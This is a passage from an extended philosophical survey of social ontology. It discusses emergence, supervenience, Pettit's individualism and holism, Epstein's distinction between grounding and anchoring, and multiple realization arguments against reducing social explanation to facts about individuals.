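Dave Elder-Vass, another critical realist, tried to say more exactly what such an arrangement adds. On his account, a property of a whole is emergent if the parts would not have it unless they were organized into that kind of whole. This resembles Durkheim's argument from combination, but Elder-Vass accepts that we can often explain the property by the parts and their relations, while denying that this explains it away. Even once we know how the men in Adam Smith's pin factory divided the work, the factory still had a capacity that the separate men lacked.

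Elder-Vass applied this to two older ideas of structure, which he found in a survey by López and Scott. As Carrigan (2014) quotes him, "institutional" structure consists of the expectations that guide how people treat each other, and "relational" structure consists of the relations themselves. Elder-Vass asked which groups have the power to make these expectations and relations effective. For a rule of table manners, he would point to a "norm circle", the group of people who are ready to approve of those who keep the rule and frown on those who don't. Each member's disapproval carries more weight because the others would back it up.

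In an organization, some powers belong to the whole and others to people in their roles. A judge can send someone to prison on Monday, but after retiring on Tuesday she can't, although her mind and body have hardly changed. The power was hers, but only because of her place in a court system.

A literacy rate is not emergent by this definition, because it is a count that would be the same if the readers had never met. The debt and the court are much better examples for critical realists than Archer's own.

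The definition also helps answer the objection, made in *Ontogenesis versus Morphogenesis*, that critical realists cannot consistently treat people as parts of emergent entities. The difficulty is clear in Archer's account, since a society that has people as its parts can't also stand apart from them. For Elder-Vass, people are plainly parts of the group. A dinner guest can belong to a norm circle and still feel pressure from its other members.

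An individualist who accepts relations between people may see no reason to mention a pin factory if the men and the way they divide the work explain the pins. Elder-Vass would answer that the men, so organized, *are* the factory. I think this removes most of the apparent disagreement about existence. The remaining question is whether we learn anything from explanations that cite the factory without mentioning who did what.

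### Sawyer's nonreductive individualism

Keith Sawyer, an American psychologist who wrote widely on emergence, held that only individuals exist and that social properties supervene on them, but that social scientists cannot replace every social explanation with one about individuals. He called this nonreductive individualism, after a similar view in the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers think that a person consists only of physical matter, but that neuroscience could not replace psychology.

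Sawyer's reason is multiple realization. A Quaker meeting and a Catholic diocese are both religious organizations, but their members relate to one another differently, so a generalization about religious organizations may not translate neatly into one about individuals. Sawyer also thought that social properties can be causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among several moderate holists who defend this view against the objection that only individuals are causes.

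So Sawyer accepts ontological individualism and rejects explanatory individualism. The others combine the two kinds of claim in different ways.

| | Ontological claim | Explanatory claim |
|---|---|---|
| Giddens | Structure is rules and resources, and exists only in practice and memory | None that follows from the duality of structure alone |
| Bhaskar | Structures are real relations between positions, and exist only through people's activity | Every social explanation mentions or presupposes some social relation |
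| Archer | Structures are emergent, and distinct from the people they condition | Explain change by following the cycle from conditioning to elaboration |
| King | There are only people and their relations, past and present | Interpret people's dealings with each other, without an autonomous structure |
| Elder-Vass | Organized groups, and people in roles, have emergent powers | Cite those powers, and explain them by the parts and their relations |
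| Sawyer | Only individuals exist | Some good explanations must cite social properties |

King's objection weakens Archer's position (middle column) the most. It hardly affects Sawyer, who already agrees that society contains nothing besides people. Sawyer also doesn't need Archer's argument from time, because even in a society with no past generations, the same social property could depend on many different arrangements of individuals. An individualist who wants to answer Sawyer has to show that explanations through individuals lose nothing important when a social property can arise in so many ways.

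## Supervenience and Pettit's distinctions

Sawyer assumes that social properties supervene on individual ones, so nothing social can differ unless something about individuals does. We have to know which individuals to compare before we can find out whether that is true.

### Two people, one president

Local supervenience compares one person with another. Philosophers define it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives a weak and a strong form, which apply to society as follows:

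- **Weak:** For any possible world w and any people x and y in w, if x and y have exactly the same individual properties, then they have exactly the same social properties.
- **Strong:** For any possible worlds w₁ and w₂, any person x in w₁ and any person y in w₂, if x and y have exactly the same individual properties, then they have exactly the same social properties.

If each world had a single voting age and no other restriction on voting, two twenty-year-olds in the same world would have the same right to vote, as the weak form requires. But a twenty-year-old could vote in a world where the voting age was 18, while an exactly similar person could not in a world where it was 21, so the strong form would fail.

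Being president violates even the weak form. Suppose the president has a perfect double in another town, with the same body, opinions and habits, who also believes that she won the election. The double is not president, because she did not get the votes. The philosopher Gregory Currie made this point in 1984 about being prime minister, which "depends on what others think and do as well" (quoted in Daniel Little, *Supervenience and the social*, 2015).

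Currie's solution was to compare whole worlds instead of single people. Social properties *globally* supervene on individual properties if and only if any two worlds with the same pattern of individual properties also have the same pattern of social properties. The president's double is not a counterexample, because voters or officials would have to act differently for her to be president, and that would change the pattern of individual properties. In *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, the philosopher Epstein (2014) includes past as well as present individual properties in the pattern. This matters because a president holds office today partly as a result of what voters did months or years ago.

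Whether the pattern includes relations between people also matters. If it includes only what each person is like alone, we could swap the president and her double without changing it. This refutes the strictest form of global supervenience, which requires every swap that preserves the individual properties to preserve the social ones too. The strict form survives if the pattern also records who voted for whom. But if "received the most votes" counts as an individual property, the president and her double are no longer individually alike, so they are no longer a counterexample to local supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict global supervenience entails strong local supervenience once we allow every relational property that we can build from the base. The choice between local and global therefore matters less than what we count as a fact about individuals,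 which Lukes's dilemma also depended on.

Most philosophers who call themselves ontological individualists accept global supervenience. In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Epstein (2009) argues that even this thesis is false, because some social facts depend on physical facts that aren't about people. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) answers that challenge.

### What supervenience does not establish

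Global supervenience doesn't tell us which individual properties correspond to which social ones, and reduction usually requires such a match. Reduction therefore implies supervenience, but not vice versa, which is why Sawyer could accept supervenience and reject reduction.

Supervenience also doesn't show which facts depend on which. Two perfect spheres can't differ in surface area without differing in volume, or in volume without differing in surface area, so each property supervenes on the other. Being employed supervenes on *not* being employed, since two people who differ in one must differ in the other, but being employed doesn't depend on not being employed. One-way supervenience doesn't establish dependence either. Being identical to oneself trivially supervenes on being an antique, because no two things can differ in whether they are identical to themselves.

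Durkheim could have accepted global supervenience too. Even if society caused all beliefs, two worlds with exactly the same beliefs and actions might still have to have the same institutions.

Epstein compares supervenience to an X-ray, which can detect that one set of facts may be built out of another. He prefers to describe how they are built in terms of grounding, the relation in which some facts make another fact obtain. For example, the fact that Barack Obama was president is grounded in the facts that he was at least 35, won a majority in the Electoral College and took the oath. Most philosophers think grounding runs in only one direction, so it captures a direction of dependence that supervenience misses. But this example does not show that facts about individuals ground all social facts.

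### Do social forces override people's reasons?

Supervenience also leaves largely open what the individuals are like. They might be controlled by social forces, or unable to think without other people. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit treated these as two separate questions in a 1992 essay on structural explanation. In *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, Little reports that they called the relation between people and social structures "vertical" and the relations among people "horizontal".

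The vertical question divides individualists from collectivists. Individualism, in Pettit's sense, is the view that social regularities do not stop us from being roughly the agents that ordinary psychology describes, who mostly act on their beliefs and desires and can correct themselves when they go wrong. This view is distinct from both ontological and explanatory individualism. Collectivists think that some social laws override ordinary psychology and make people behave in ways that their own attitudes would not explain.

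Pettit returned to the question in "Three Issues in Social Ontology", a chapter in Zahle and Collin's 2014 edited volume. Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, he traces collectivism to the statistics on crime, suicide and illness that European states began to publish around 1820. The figures were surprisingly steady, and many readers inferred that something was silently controlling people, as gravity controls the planets. Tolstoy wrote in *War and Peace* that laws governing human behaviour destroyed the foundations on which historians had worked. But steady totals are weak evidence of control, as they were in Durkheim's study of suicide.

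Pettit has three arguments for individualism. The first is that collectivists need an extra social force to push people away from what their psychology would lead them to do, much as vitalists in biology believed in a special life force. We should accept such a force only if we can't explain the evidence without it. The second is that we can explain the evidence without it. If unemployment raises crime, it does so by giving more people a motive to steal and the free time to do it, which makes psychological sense. The third is that we could hardly go on talking, reasoning with each other or resenting an injury if we stopped believing that people respond to reasons.

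The third argument shows that collectivism would be hard to live with, which doesn't make it false. The first two are strong, but few people hold the view they defeat. Pettit's main example of someone who does is Durkheim, but that is a harsh reading of Durkheim, who also planned to ask how social causes took effect in particular people.

Pettit separates collectivism from a milder view, that some social laws are consistent with psychology but can't be derived from it. For example, if early human groups survived only when their members united against enemies, and we inherited this tendency, then the law that societies unite under threat would be true because of evolution. Pettit replies that people have long known this tendency in themselves, so it already belongs to ordinary psychology. He admits that this answers only one example.

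### Can a person think alone?

Atomists and holists disagree on the horizontal question, which is whether a person's capacity to think depends on relations with other people. Holism in this sense is a thesis about minds, so someone can accept it without being an explanatory holist.

Little objects that the 1992 essay made this a question of "logical" dependence without explaining the word. If we list an impulse towards reciprocity among people's basic traits, atomism becomes false by definition, because reciprocity requires somebody else. In the 2014 chapter Pettit avoids the problem by setting aside both a merely causal reading and a logical one. Everybody agrees that children need adults to develop, so the causal reading would make holism obvious. Holism would be hopeless on the logical reading, because we can at least imagine a mind that has always been alone.

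Pettit instead asks about dependence that is *constitutive* but not logically necessary, and illustrates it with antibodies. Your immunity to a disease consists in having the antibodies in your blood; they don't cause you to become immune some time later. Yet you might have been immune in some other way. Holists hold that our ability to reason depends on relations with other people in a similar way.

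His argument for holism comes from a problem about rules that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised and the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous:

1. Reasoning requires following rules. Even deciding whether to call a new shape "regular" means applying a rule for the word.
2. We can't learn every such rule from a definition, because definitions use other words. We learn the basic ones from examples, such as squares, circles and triangles set beside irregular shapes.
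3. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so something else must determine which rule we are trying to follow.
4. The examples give us a disposition to continue in a certain way, and we can use it to pick out "that rule". Similarly, a walker may know a route only by recognizing each landmark when she reaches it.
5. This is not enough, because a person with only her own disposition has no reason to think that she could ever be wrong about the rule, and following a rule requires the possibility of getting it wrong.
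6. Other people supply this possibility. When they classify a shape differently, we assume that there is a common pattern to get right and look for something that misled one of us, such as bad light. The rule is the one that our dispositions reveal when nothing of this kind interferes.
7. So the ability to follow rules, and with it the ability to reason, depends on interaction with others. Past interaction is enough, which is why we can go on reasoning when we are alone.

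The fifth step is the most doubtful. The philosopher Simon Blackburn proposed that a person could instead defer to her own disposition as it works under reliable conditions. Somebody who had always been alone might call a shape regular at dusk, call it irregular the next morning, and conclude that the poor light had misled her. Pettit asks how she could tell which conditions are reliable, but a community has to work that out too, and it could share a mistake. Pettit's better reply is that Blackburn's account doesn't explain why we assume that other people mean the same by "regular" as we do. This supports the view that a *shared* language depends on interaction more strongly than it supports the view that all reasoning does.

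Pettit sketches another argument for holism. When we say what we intend to do, we commit ourselves, and can't later excuse a change of course by saying we misread our own minds. He doubts that anyone could learn this by making promises to herself, since, as Hobbes wrote, a person bound only to himself "is not bound".

### Why Pettit is both an individualist and a holist

The two questions allow four combinations.

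| | Atomism: people can think independently of others | Holism: thinking depends on relations with others |
|---|---|---|
| **Individualism: social laws don't override people's agency** | Hobbes | Pettit |
| **Collectivism: some social laws override it** | No well-known example | Durkheim, as Pettit reads him |

Hobbes's atomism is less simple than his comparison of men to mushrooms suggests. He thought that people could not reason without language, which sounds holist, but he also thought that one person could have invented language alone. Durkheim belongs on the right because he later argued, in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), that basic categories such as time and cause come from society. The empty combination is at least consistent. Individuals could think in complete isolation, but once they formed a society, its laws would sometimes make them act against their own reasons.

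Pettit can be both an individualist and a holist because the source of an ability doesn't determine who controls its use. We depend on other people for our English, but that doesn't let them decide what we say in it. Evidence that people are thoroughly social is therefore a reason to reject atomism, but not a reason to accept collectivism.

Little complains that the vertical question mixes whether individuals are free with whether small-scale or large-scale explanations come first, and that only the second matters to sociologists. He is right that these are different. Pettit's individualism mainly concerns freedom, and it is compatible with his and Jackson's view that unemployment can explain crime. But it bears somewhat on method, because it gives sociologists reason to distrust any proposed law that would make people's behaviour unintelligible.

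### Singularism

Pettit's third issue is whether only individual human beings are agents, as singularists think, or whether certain groups "can also perform in an agential role". The dispute is old. In 1246, Pope Innocent IV decreed that nobody could excommunicate a group, since it had no soul, and called it a *persona ficta*. Theologians took this to mean that a group was only a fictional person, but lawyers treated guilds, towns and universities as artificial persons, which could own property and go to court.

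Pettit accepts that the members of many groups merely have something in common, such as red hair. He also wouldn't count a group as an agent in its own right if its view on each issue followed from its members' views on that issue. But he argues that a group that pursues goals reliably can't work that way. Suppose three trustees are considering a new school. Each thinks the plan meets two of three conditions, but each doubts a different one.

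| | Needed? | Affordable? | Safe? | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The board holds by majority vote that the school is needed, that it is affordable and that it is safe, but also that it is not all three. To act consistently, the board has to give up one of these judgments. It may even conclude that the plan meets every condition, a claim that every trustee rejects. Pettit cites mathematical results, some of which he proved with Christian List, showing that many procedures besides majority voting have the same problem.

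Weber, Popper and Agassi mostly asserted that only individuals have aims, so Pettit's argument for the other side is valuable. It assumes nothing mysterious, because the board still consists only of trustees and the way they organize their decisions. But a singularist can reply that the trustees simply agreed on a rule for settling conflicts, and that the board's judgment follows from their votes and that rule. Pettit has shown that the group's view on one issue need not follow from the members' views on the same issue. Whether this makes the group an agent depends on his test for agency, and he concedes that there is no agreed test.

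### Little's doubts

In *Are social facts reducible to something?* (2007), Little reported that people took it as obvious that social facts supervene on individuals. In *Supervenience of the social?* (2013), he was less satisfied with supervenience because he thought an institution's history explains its present features better than its current members do.

Little goes further in *The micro and the social* (2025). Pettit defines physicalism as the view that physical particles compose everything and physical laws govern it. From this definition, Little constructs a parallel doctrine about society, replacing particles with people and physics with psychology. Pettit's papers on physicalism don't propose this parallel.

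Little's first objection is that supervenience is trivial when applied to society. Soybeans cost 1,060.50 on the Chicago exchange on 1 May 2023 and again on 1 May 2025, but 1,000.00 on 1 May 2024. The traders' thoughts and actions were different on all three dates, even though the price was the same on two of them. So every social difference comes with an individual difference. This makes supervenience useless as a guide to research, since nobody will find two societies with exactly the same individual facts. It doesn't make the thesis trivial, because supervenience is also about worlds that could have existed. The thesis would be false if a price could have been different while everything about every trader, past and present, stayed the same.

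His second objection imagines two would-be dictators. Both start with similar populations, whose members want to satisfy their preferences and avoid disaster, and can trust each other. One dictator meets little resistance, people grow passive, and after ten years much of the population applauds him. The other's supporters use violence too early, alarmed citizens form circles of trust, and after ten years his power is precarious. Little concludes that similar individuals can make up different regimes. But by then the individuals are similar only in their general capacities, since citizens in one country applaud while those in the other trust their neighbours and resist. The story refutes Mill's hope of explaining societies by a common human nature, but not global supervenience, especially if the pattern includes the past.

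Little's most serious objection is that societies form the people who make them up, whereas particles have the same properties whatever they are part of. Because individuals and society influence each other, he finds it unconvincing to say that individuals "fix" social facts, and he thinks no version of individualism will do as an account of what society is. But Pettit's holism already grants that people are socially formed. Individuals and society can also influence each other over time even if, at each moment, society is made up of individuals. A hurricane changes the paths of the air molecules it sweeps up, yet it consists of moving air. Little's objection does count against anyone who hopes to describe the individuals first and add society afterwards, because a complete description of the individuals would already mention the institutions that formed them.

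## Whether social facts depend on more than individuals

Brian Epstein rejects a claim that individualists and many holists share, that all the facts about people together settle the social facts. In *The Ant Trap* (2015), he says that social scientists picture a society as made of people much as an ant colony is made of ants, and he calls this picture "anthropocentric". His objection goes further than Little's complaint that society forms its members, because he thinks that even a complete description of all the people, however they came to be that way, would leave out some of what makes the social facts what they are.

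### Insolvent overnight

Epstein's main example, which Guala (2022) quotes in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, is the coffee company Starbucks. Suppose the company is struggling and has too little insurance. Late one night, a power surge breaks the blenders and refrigerators in some of its shops, the ice melts and the milk spoils. The company's debts now exceed its assets, so it is insolvent, although its owners, employees and accountants have been asleep the whole time.

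Suppose the company had assets of $500 million and debts of $498 million, and the surge destroyed $3 million worth of equipment and stock. Suppose also that a second world is exactly the same except that the surge never happened. At three in the morning, the people in both worlds have the same beliefs, habits and history of dealings with each other. But the company is insolvent by $1 million in the world with the surge and solvent by $2 million in the world without it.

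The worlds differ in whether the refrigerators work, but people in both would pay the same for a working refrigerator, and the same for a broken one. This answers a possible objection that value is in people's minds, since a refrigerator is worth only what somebody would pay for it.

The example refutes the thesis that all social properties globally supervene on individual properties, if "individual properties" means people's minds, bodies, actions and relations to one another up to the present. The definition has to exclude the future because people's thoughts in the two worlds will differ once somebody finds the spoiled milk. An individualist could include the future as well, but it would be odd if the company's insolvency at three depended on what an employee discovers at six.

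A stranger example avoids the problem of discovery. Suppose a state grants a lifetime income to everyone born on a day when an even number of stars explode. Nobody may ever be able to find out which days those were, so two worlds could differ in who is entitled to the money without differing in what anyone thinks or does. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig made up this case to state the objection clearly, but defends a psychological account of society against it in *Psychologism*.

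Neither example shows that social facts depend on anything beyond people and things, and neither involves a group mind. Some social facts may still depend on individuals alone. Guala's example is racism, understood simply as prejudice. If racism is rising in Britain, that is a fact about what people there think and feel.

Epstein's other examples vary in strength. He pointed out in 2009 that there would be no cellists without cellos, whatever anyone thought, and that the result of the 2000 US presidential election depended on partly punched ballot cards that Florida's machines did not count. These examples make the same point as the refrigerators. In *The Ant Trap* he also says that the nine justices of the US Supreme Court don't determine the court's powers, or even who its members are. He is right, but this is an objection only to someone who considers the nine justices alone. An ontological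 individualist can also include the people who gave the court its powers and appointed its members.

### What makes a piece of paper a dollar

Epstein thinks philosophers missed such cases partly because they did not distinguish between two ways in which people might "make" the social world. One is grounding, as when an election and an oath make somebody president. The other is anchoring, in which certain facts, called anchors, set up the conditions for a kind of social fact to obtain. Epstein calls those conditions a frame principle. The table applies these terms to a simplified account of dollar bills and to Epstein's own example of a recycling bin.

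| | Dollar bill | Recycling bin |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds** | An official press printed this piece of paper by the prescribed procedure | This is a large blue plastic can on the pavement |
| **Frame principle** | Any paper printed in that way is a dollar bill | Any large blue plastic can on the pavement is a recycling bin |
| **Anchors** | Americans accept this condition for being a dollar | Townspeople accept this condition for being a recycling bin, and regularly treat blue cans accordingly |

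To find out whether a bill is counterfeit, we ask where it came from. Under the condition in the table, a genuine bill that slipped behind the press and was never seen by anyone is still a dollar, and a perfect forgery that everybody accepts is not. To explain why coming from that press matters, we have to refer to the anchors.

Theorists disagree about what anchors such conditions. The philosopher John Searle holds that a community anchors them by collectively accepting a rule. David Hume appealed to conventions, in which people see a common interest and behave accordingly, and the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart appealed to attitudes together with regular practice.

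In these terms, ontological individualism is the thesis that facts about individuals fully ground every social fact, and anchor individualism is the thesis that they fully anchor every frame principle. Either could be true without the other. If only the townspeople's attitudes anchor the condition for being a recycling bin, anchor individualism holds for recycling bins. But ontological individualism fails for them, because being blue and plastic is part of what makes something a recycling bin.

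Being a senior citizen can illustrate the reverse. In Epstein's example, anyone who is at least 65 is a senior citizen, and a person's age is a fact about an individual. But the law may set the age threshold, and Epstein thinks the physical record of a statute can help anchor a legal category. If so, ontological individualism holds for senior citizens, but anchor individualism does not.

Epstein also says that if one thesis is true, the other is very unlikely to be true. This is plausible in one direction. If people's attitudes can set any condition they like, people will eventually set conditions about things other than people, such as plastic, paper or exploding stars, and ontological individualism will be false.

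Epstein also doubts anchor individualism. According to *Collective Attitudes and the Anthropocentric View*, a commentary on his book, he thinks it highly unlikely that individual attitudes alone anchor the social world, and expects different categories to have different kinds of anchors. In *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, Guala objects that the book does not justify this pluralism, which he traces to an ambiguity between particular things and kinds of things.

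### Can individualists count the refrigerators?

Individualists can reply by adding material things to the base, a position Guala calls "extended individualism". Some of its defenders say that individualists have always held this view. They have some evidence, since Watkins wrote in 1959 that only people and their "material resources and environment" cause historical events. But Guala also quotes narrower statements. Sawyer, for example, wrote in 2002 that social things are nothing but combinations of individuals and their properties. Epstein's example refutes Sawyer's version but not Watkins's.

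It is hard to know how much to add. Adding the things people own would account for the Starbucks example, but not the exploding stars. If we add every physical fact, the thesis no longer gives individuals any special place. Epstein argued in 2009 that ontological individualism is true only if we weaken it until it is equivalent to physicalism. We could also disguise the additions as facts about people, so that "there is a blue can outside my house" becomes a property of mine, but then almost anything is a fact about an individual. Lukes's dilemma about explanation thus also applies to claims about what exists.

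Guala instead restricts the social side of the relation, arguing that individualists need to account only for "projectible" social properties, the ones that support prediction and explanation in social science. A theory of corkscrews can ignore whether they are steel or aluminium, because both are rigid enough to pull a cork. Similarly, economists use general concepts such as cost, revenue and profit, and no economic theory mentions power surges in coffee shops. The economics dictionaries Guala consulted define even technology, which sounds material, as a kind of knowledge. He claims only that nobody has yet refuted ontological individualism for projectible properties, not that he has proved it.

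Guala is right that a theory of firms can leave out blenders. But it can't easily leave out solvency, and the example shows that a firm's solvency depends partly on the condition of its equipment. Guala answers that what matters to economists is the firm's capacity to generate value, and that standard theory treats value as a property of individuals. This answer has the same problem, because what customers would pay for cold milk doesn't determine whether the milk is cold.

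Fonseca (2024), in *Ontological wars in economics*, disputes a related case of Epstein's, in which the weather changes macroeconomic facts without any change in microeconomic ones. *Ontological Individualism Defended*, published in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* in January 2026, offers two responses to the challenge from physical factors and concludes that ontological individualism survives it.

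### Ludwig's psychological account

Ludwig accepts that social facts depend partly on physical facts but denies that this is a problem for individualism. If my house in the woods burns down, I no longer own a house in the woods, even if nobody ever learns of the fire. He thinks it safe to say that no one ever regarded this as an objection to explaining society through psychology.

He uses "psychologism" for the view that we can explain every social fact by individual agents; their psychological states, actions and non-social relations to one another; and their physical surroundings, so far as the agents' psychology makes these relevant. To "explain" a social fact here means to give a true description, in non-social terms, that entails it. Psychologism is therefore a claim about what social facts consist in, not about what causes them.

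Ludwig uses the relevance condition to try to avoid adding the whole physical universe. The number of exploding stars has social significance only because people decided that it should affect who gets an income.

Ludwig builds his account up from small groups. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet for lunch but forgot to say where. They each gain 3 if they meet at the nearer and better café, 1 if they meet at the farther one, and nothing if they miss each other. In standard game theory, each can conclude only that they should go wherever the other goes, yet people in this position easily choose the nearer café. Ludwig's larger complaint is that such models treat other people as features of the environment, whereas we also intend to do things together. He analyses these shared intentions as intentions of each member, then uses them to explain conventions, money and organizations.

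On Ludwig's account, organizations do not have minds of their own. When we say that France intends to retaliate against another country, he thinks we mean roughly that retaliation is official policy, which depends on what officials have done in their roles. We don't mean that every French citizen, or even every official, intends to retaliate. Ludwig accepts Pettit's point that a voting procedure can produce a policy that the voters individually think is not the best one, but does not conclude that the group has attitudes in the sense that people do.

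Psychologism requires that we be able to describe enough of the psychological facts without using social concepts. A bank customer's belief that she has made a deposit would not qualify as it stands. Ludwig grants that the content of many of our thoughts depends on how our community uses words, but argues that more basic thoughts can explain how the community came to have a language. He also rejects Pettit's claim that thinking itself depends on other people. If everybody else died tonight, he says, you would wake up with all your capacities intact. Pettit could agree, since he requires only past interaction, so Ludwig adds that the world might have begun five minutes ago, with no past interaction. Someone persuaded by Pettit's argument about rules may doubt that such a newly created person would really be reasoning.

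Ludwig describes his account of society as a sketch, so it is hard to say whether he can meet the demand, but his answer to Epstein doesn't depend on that. In Epstein's terms, Ludwig counts refrigerators and stars among the grounds of social facts, and says that people's psychology makes them relevant. This is close to anchor individualism, and it gives up ontological individualism in the narrow sense that Epstein attacks. Ludwig and Epstein therefore disagree less about Starbucks than about whether psychology and action are enough to set up the conditions for social facts.

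### Are anchors just more grounds?

Jonathan Schaffer agrees with Epstein that facts about printing and facts about acceptance play different roles, but denies that they involve two different relations. In *Anchoring as Grounding* (2019), he treats anchoring as one kind of grounding. On this view, the full grounds of "this is a dollar" include both the bill's origin and the fact that people accept the condition for being a dollar.

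Epstein (2019) replies in *Anchoring versus Grounding* with a more serious example, since both sides regard the account of dollars as a toy. In it, a judge has to decide whether the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić is a war criminal. His lawyers might argue that he did not order the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, or that ordering such a massacre is not a war crime. The first argument is about the grounds, while the second is about the condition for being a war criminal, which treaties, court decisions and the customs of states have anchored.

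Epstein then keeps our condition fixed and applies it to possible worlds in which nobody ever set it up. His argument has four premises:

1. The treaties, decisions and customs are part of what makes Mladić a war criminal, in a non-causal sense.
2. He would also be a war criminal in some possible world where he did the same things but there were no such treaties, decisions or customs, nor any substitutes for them.
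3. That he is a war criminal is an ordinary fact about a world, with no hidden reference to other possible worlds.
4. Ordinary facts that have grounds have sufficient grounds among the ordinary facts of their own world.

In the world without treaties, then, the atrocities and the war they took place in must be enough to ground the fact that he is a war criminal. The treaties of our world are not among the grounds. But they help explain the fact, by the first premise, so they must do so through some other relation.

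Schaffer accepts the second premise and offers two ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to deny the third premise by saying that being a war criminal is actually a relation between a person and a rule, which may belong to another world. Schaffer compares this with being taller than Schaffer, which is true of Hagrid, the giant in the Harry Potter books, even though the two live in different worlds. Epstein replies that simple properties don't normally work like this, and that it is unclear which rule would apply where. When we ask whether there were baristas in ancient Egypt, we use our own idea of a barista.

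One could also deny the first premise, and say that the treaties only define the English term "war criminal" and have nothing to do with what makes Mladić one. Epstein answers with a category that had no name. Americans have a taboo on eating dogs, rats and most insects, and he coined the term "un-American food" for whatever the taboo covers. He argues that a world inhabited only by dogs would be full of un-American food, even though it never contained any Americans. The category existed before he named it, so a definition can't have created it.

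This answers the point about definitions well, but all these examples rely on the second premise, which the philosopher Katherine Hawley rejects, according to Epstein. She can say that a world without laws of war contains people who did what we call war crimes, but no war criminals. I find Epstein's judgment more natural for war criminals than for presidents, because it is hard to believe that someone could be president of the United States in a world where nobody had ever set up that office or anything like it.

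The Starbucks example challenges ontological individualism whether or not Schaffer is right. His view adds attitudes to the grounds of a social fact, but doesn't remove the refrigerators or blue plastic. It could even strengthen the challenge. If physical records help to anchor a law, and anchors are grounds, then being a senior citizen no longer depends only on facts about individuals.

### What follows for explanation

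If Epstein is right, a common argument for explanatory individualism fails. The argument is that social facts are nothing more than facts about individuals, so it must be possible, at least in principle, to explain them through individuals. Starbucks's insolvency very probably can't be explained that way. We might trace the power surge to an electrician's mistake, but we would still need the wiring and the refrigerators to explain how that mistake affected the company's accounts.

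This doesn't make explanatory holism true, because a refrigerator is neither a person nor a social fact. Someone could accept everything Epstein says about Starbucks and still hold that individuals and their material circumstances are enough to explain every social phenomenon. Popper's example of the pedestrian already included material circumstances, such as the cars in his way. An individualist who always allowed for such things has to restate the doctrine more carefully, but can keep giving the same explanations.

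In *The Ant Trap*, Epstein suggests that social scientists make poor models partly because they misunderstand what social things consist of, and he gives the neglect of financial markets before the 2008 crisis as an example. Guala replies that anyone who thinks material properties belong in social theory should show that including them improves its predictions or makes it more useful for policy. That seems fair, because accountants were already counting the refrigerators, and the Starbucks example doesn't by itself tell an economist which other objects to include in a model.

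## Whether explanations that cite social facts can be dispensed with

Suppose, contrary to Epstein's refrigerator example, that facts about individuals fix every social fact. Then whenever a social fact causes something, the actions and relations of some people also cause it. Perhaps social scientists could describe those people instead of citing social facts, at least with unlimited time and information. Mandelbaum's argument that nobody can translate "bank teller" into terms about individuals doesn't rule this out, because one explanation can replace another without meaning the same thing.

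### One word for many arrangements of people

In the 1980s, holists borrowed an argument from the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had argued that psychology does not reduce to physics, because creatures with very different bodies could have the same mental states. In 1986 the philosopher Harold Kincaid made the same argument about society.

The argument is about reduction in Ernest Nagel's sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two steps. First, we connect each social term to a description of individuals by a "bridge law", under which the term and the description always apply to the same cases. Then we derive the social theory's laws from the bridge laws and laws about individuals. Suppose it were a law that bankrupt states always have revolutions. To reduce it, we would need a description A that fits the people of all bankrupt states and no others,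 a description B that fits the people of all states in revolution and no others, and a law that people who fit A will come to fit B.

Kincaid thought that no such description exists for "revolution". In France in 1789, deputies defied the king who had summoned them. In Russia in 1917, soldiers mutinied and a small party later seized power. In Iran in 1979, strikes and religious crowds brought down the shah. The people in these cases had different beliefs and stood in different relations to each other. Kincaid said the same of "bureaucracy" and "peer group", and all three are cases of multiple realization.

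Levine and colleagues made a similar argument in 1987, comparing social properties to biological fitness. A gazelle may be fit because it runs fast and a cactus because it stores water, but no physical feature is common to all fit organisms. Chemical compounds are different, since every sample of water contains the same kinds of atoms bonded in the same way. Erik Olin Wright, one of Levine's two co-authors, discussed the comparison with students in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Interrogations #5* (2004). He agreed that sociology could have turned out like chemistry, but found it "wildly implausible" that it had.

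One student objected that a bridge law could connect "revolution" to a long list of arrangements, so that a revolution is anything that matches B₁ or B₂ or B₃ and so on. Wright replied that he couldn't see what it would mean to replace a simple claim about fitness with a nearly infinite number of claims about its instances. The list would also never be complete, because the next revolution may happen in a way nobody has thought of.

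*Is Multiple Realizability a Valid Argument against Methodological Individualism?* (2017) objects that relying on multiple realization makes it impossible to identify social phenomena. But a historian can see that a mass movement forced out a government without listing every way this could happen, even though she can only find out whether a revolution happened by looking at what people did.

### Why this refutes only one kind of reduction

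A better reply for individualists is that they don't need Nagel's kind of reduction. Guala notes that multiple realization is less of a problem for mechanistic reduction, which explains a thing by how its parts work together. Elster wanted this kind of explanation when he demanded mechanisms. He wanted to know who did what in a given revolution, and it would not have troubled him that the answer differs between Russia and France.

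Philosophers put this in terms of types and tokens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens, because 1 occurs twice. Revolution is a type, and the French Revolution is a token of it. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, points out that people who use the multiple realization argument usually accept that each particular social object is identical to some individuals taken together, and deny only that social types match individual-level types.

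Elliott Sober, who wrote the 1987 article with Levine and Wright, later criticized the argument. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) discusses Putnam's example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought that the shapes and sizes explain this and the molecules do not, because the result would be the same with different molecules. Sober answers that a description of the molecules may contain more than Putnam wants to know, but it still explains the result, whereas the peg's colour does not. Likewise, if different cigarettes contained different carcinogens, chemistry would still help explain why smokers get cancer.

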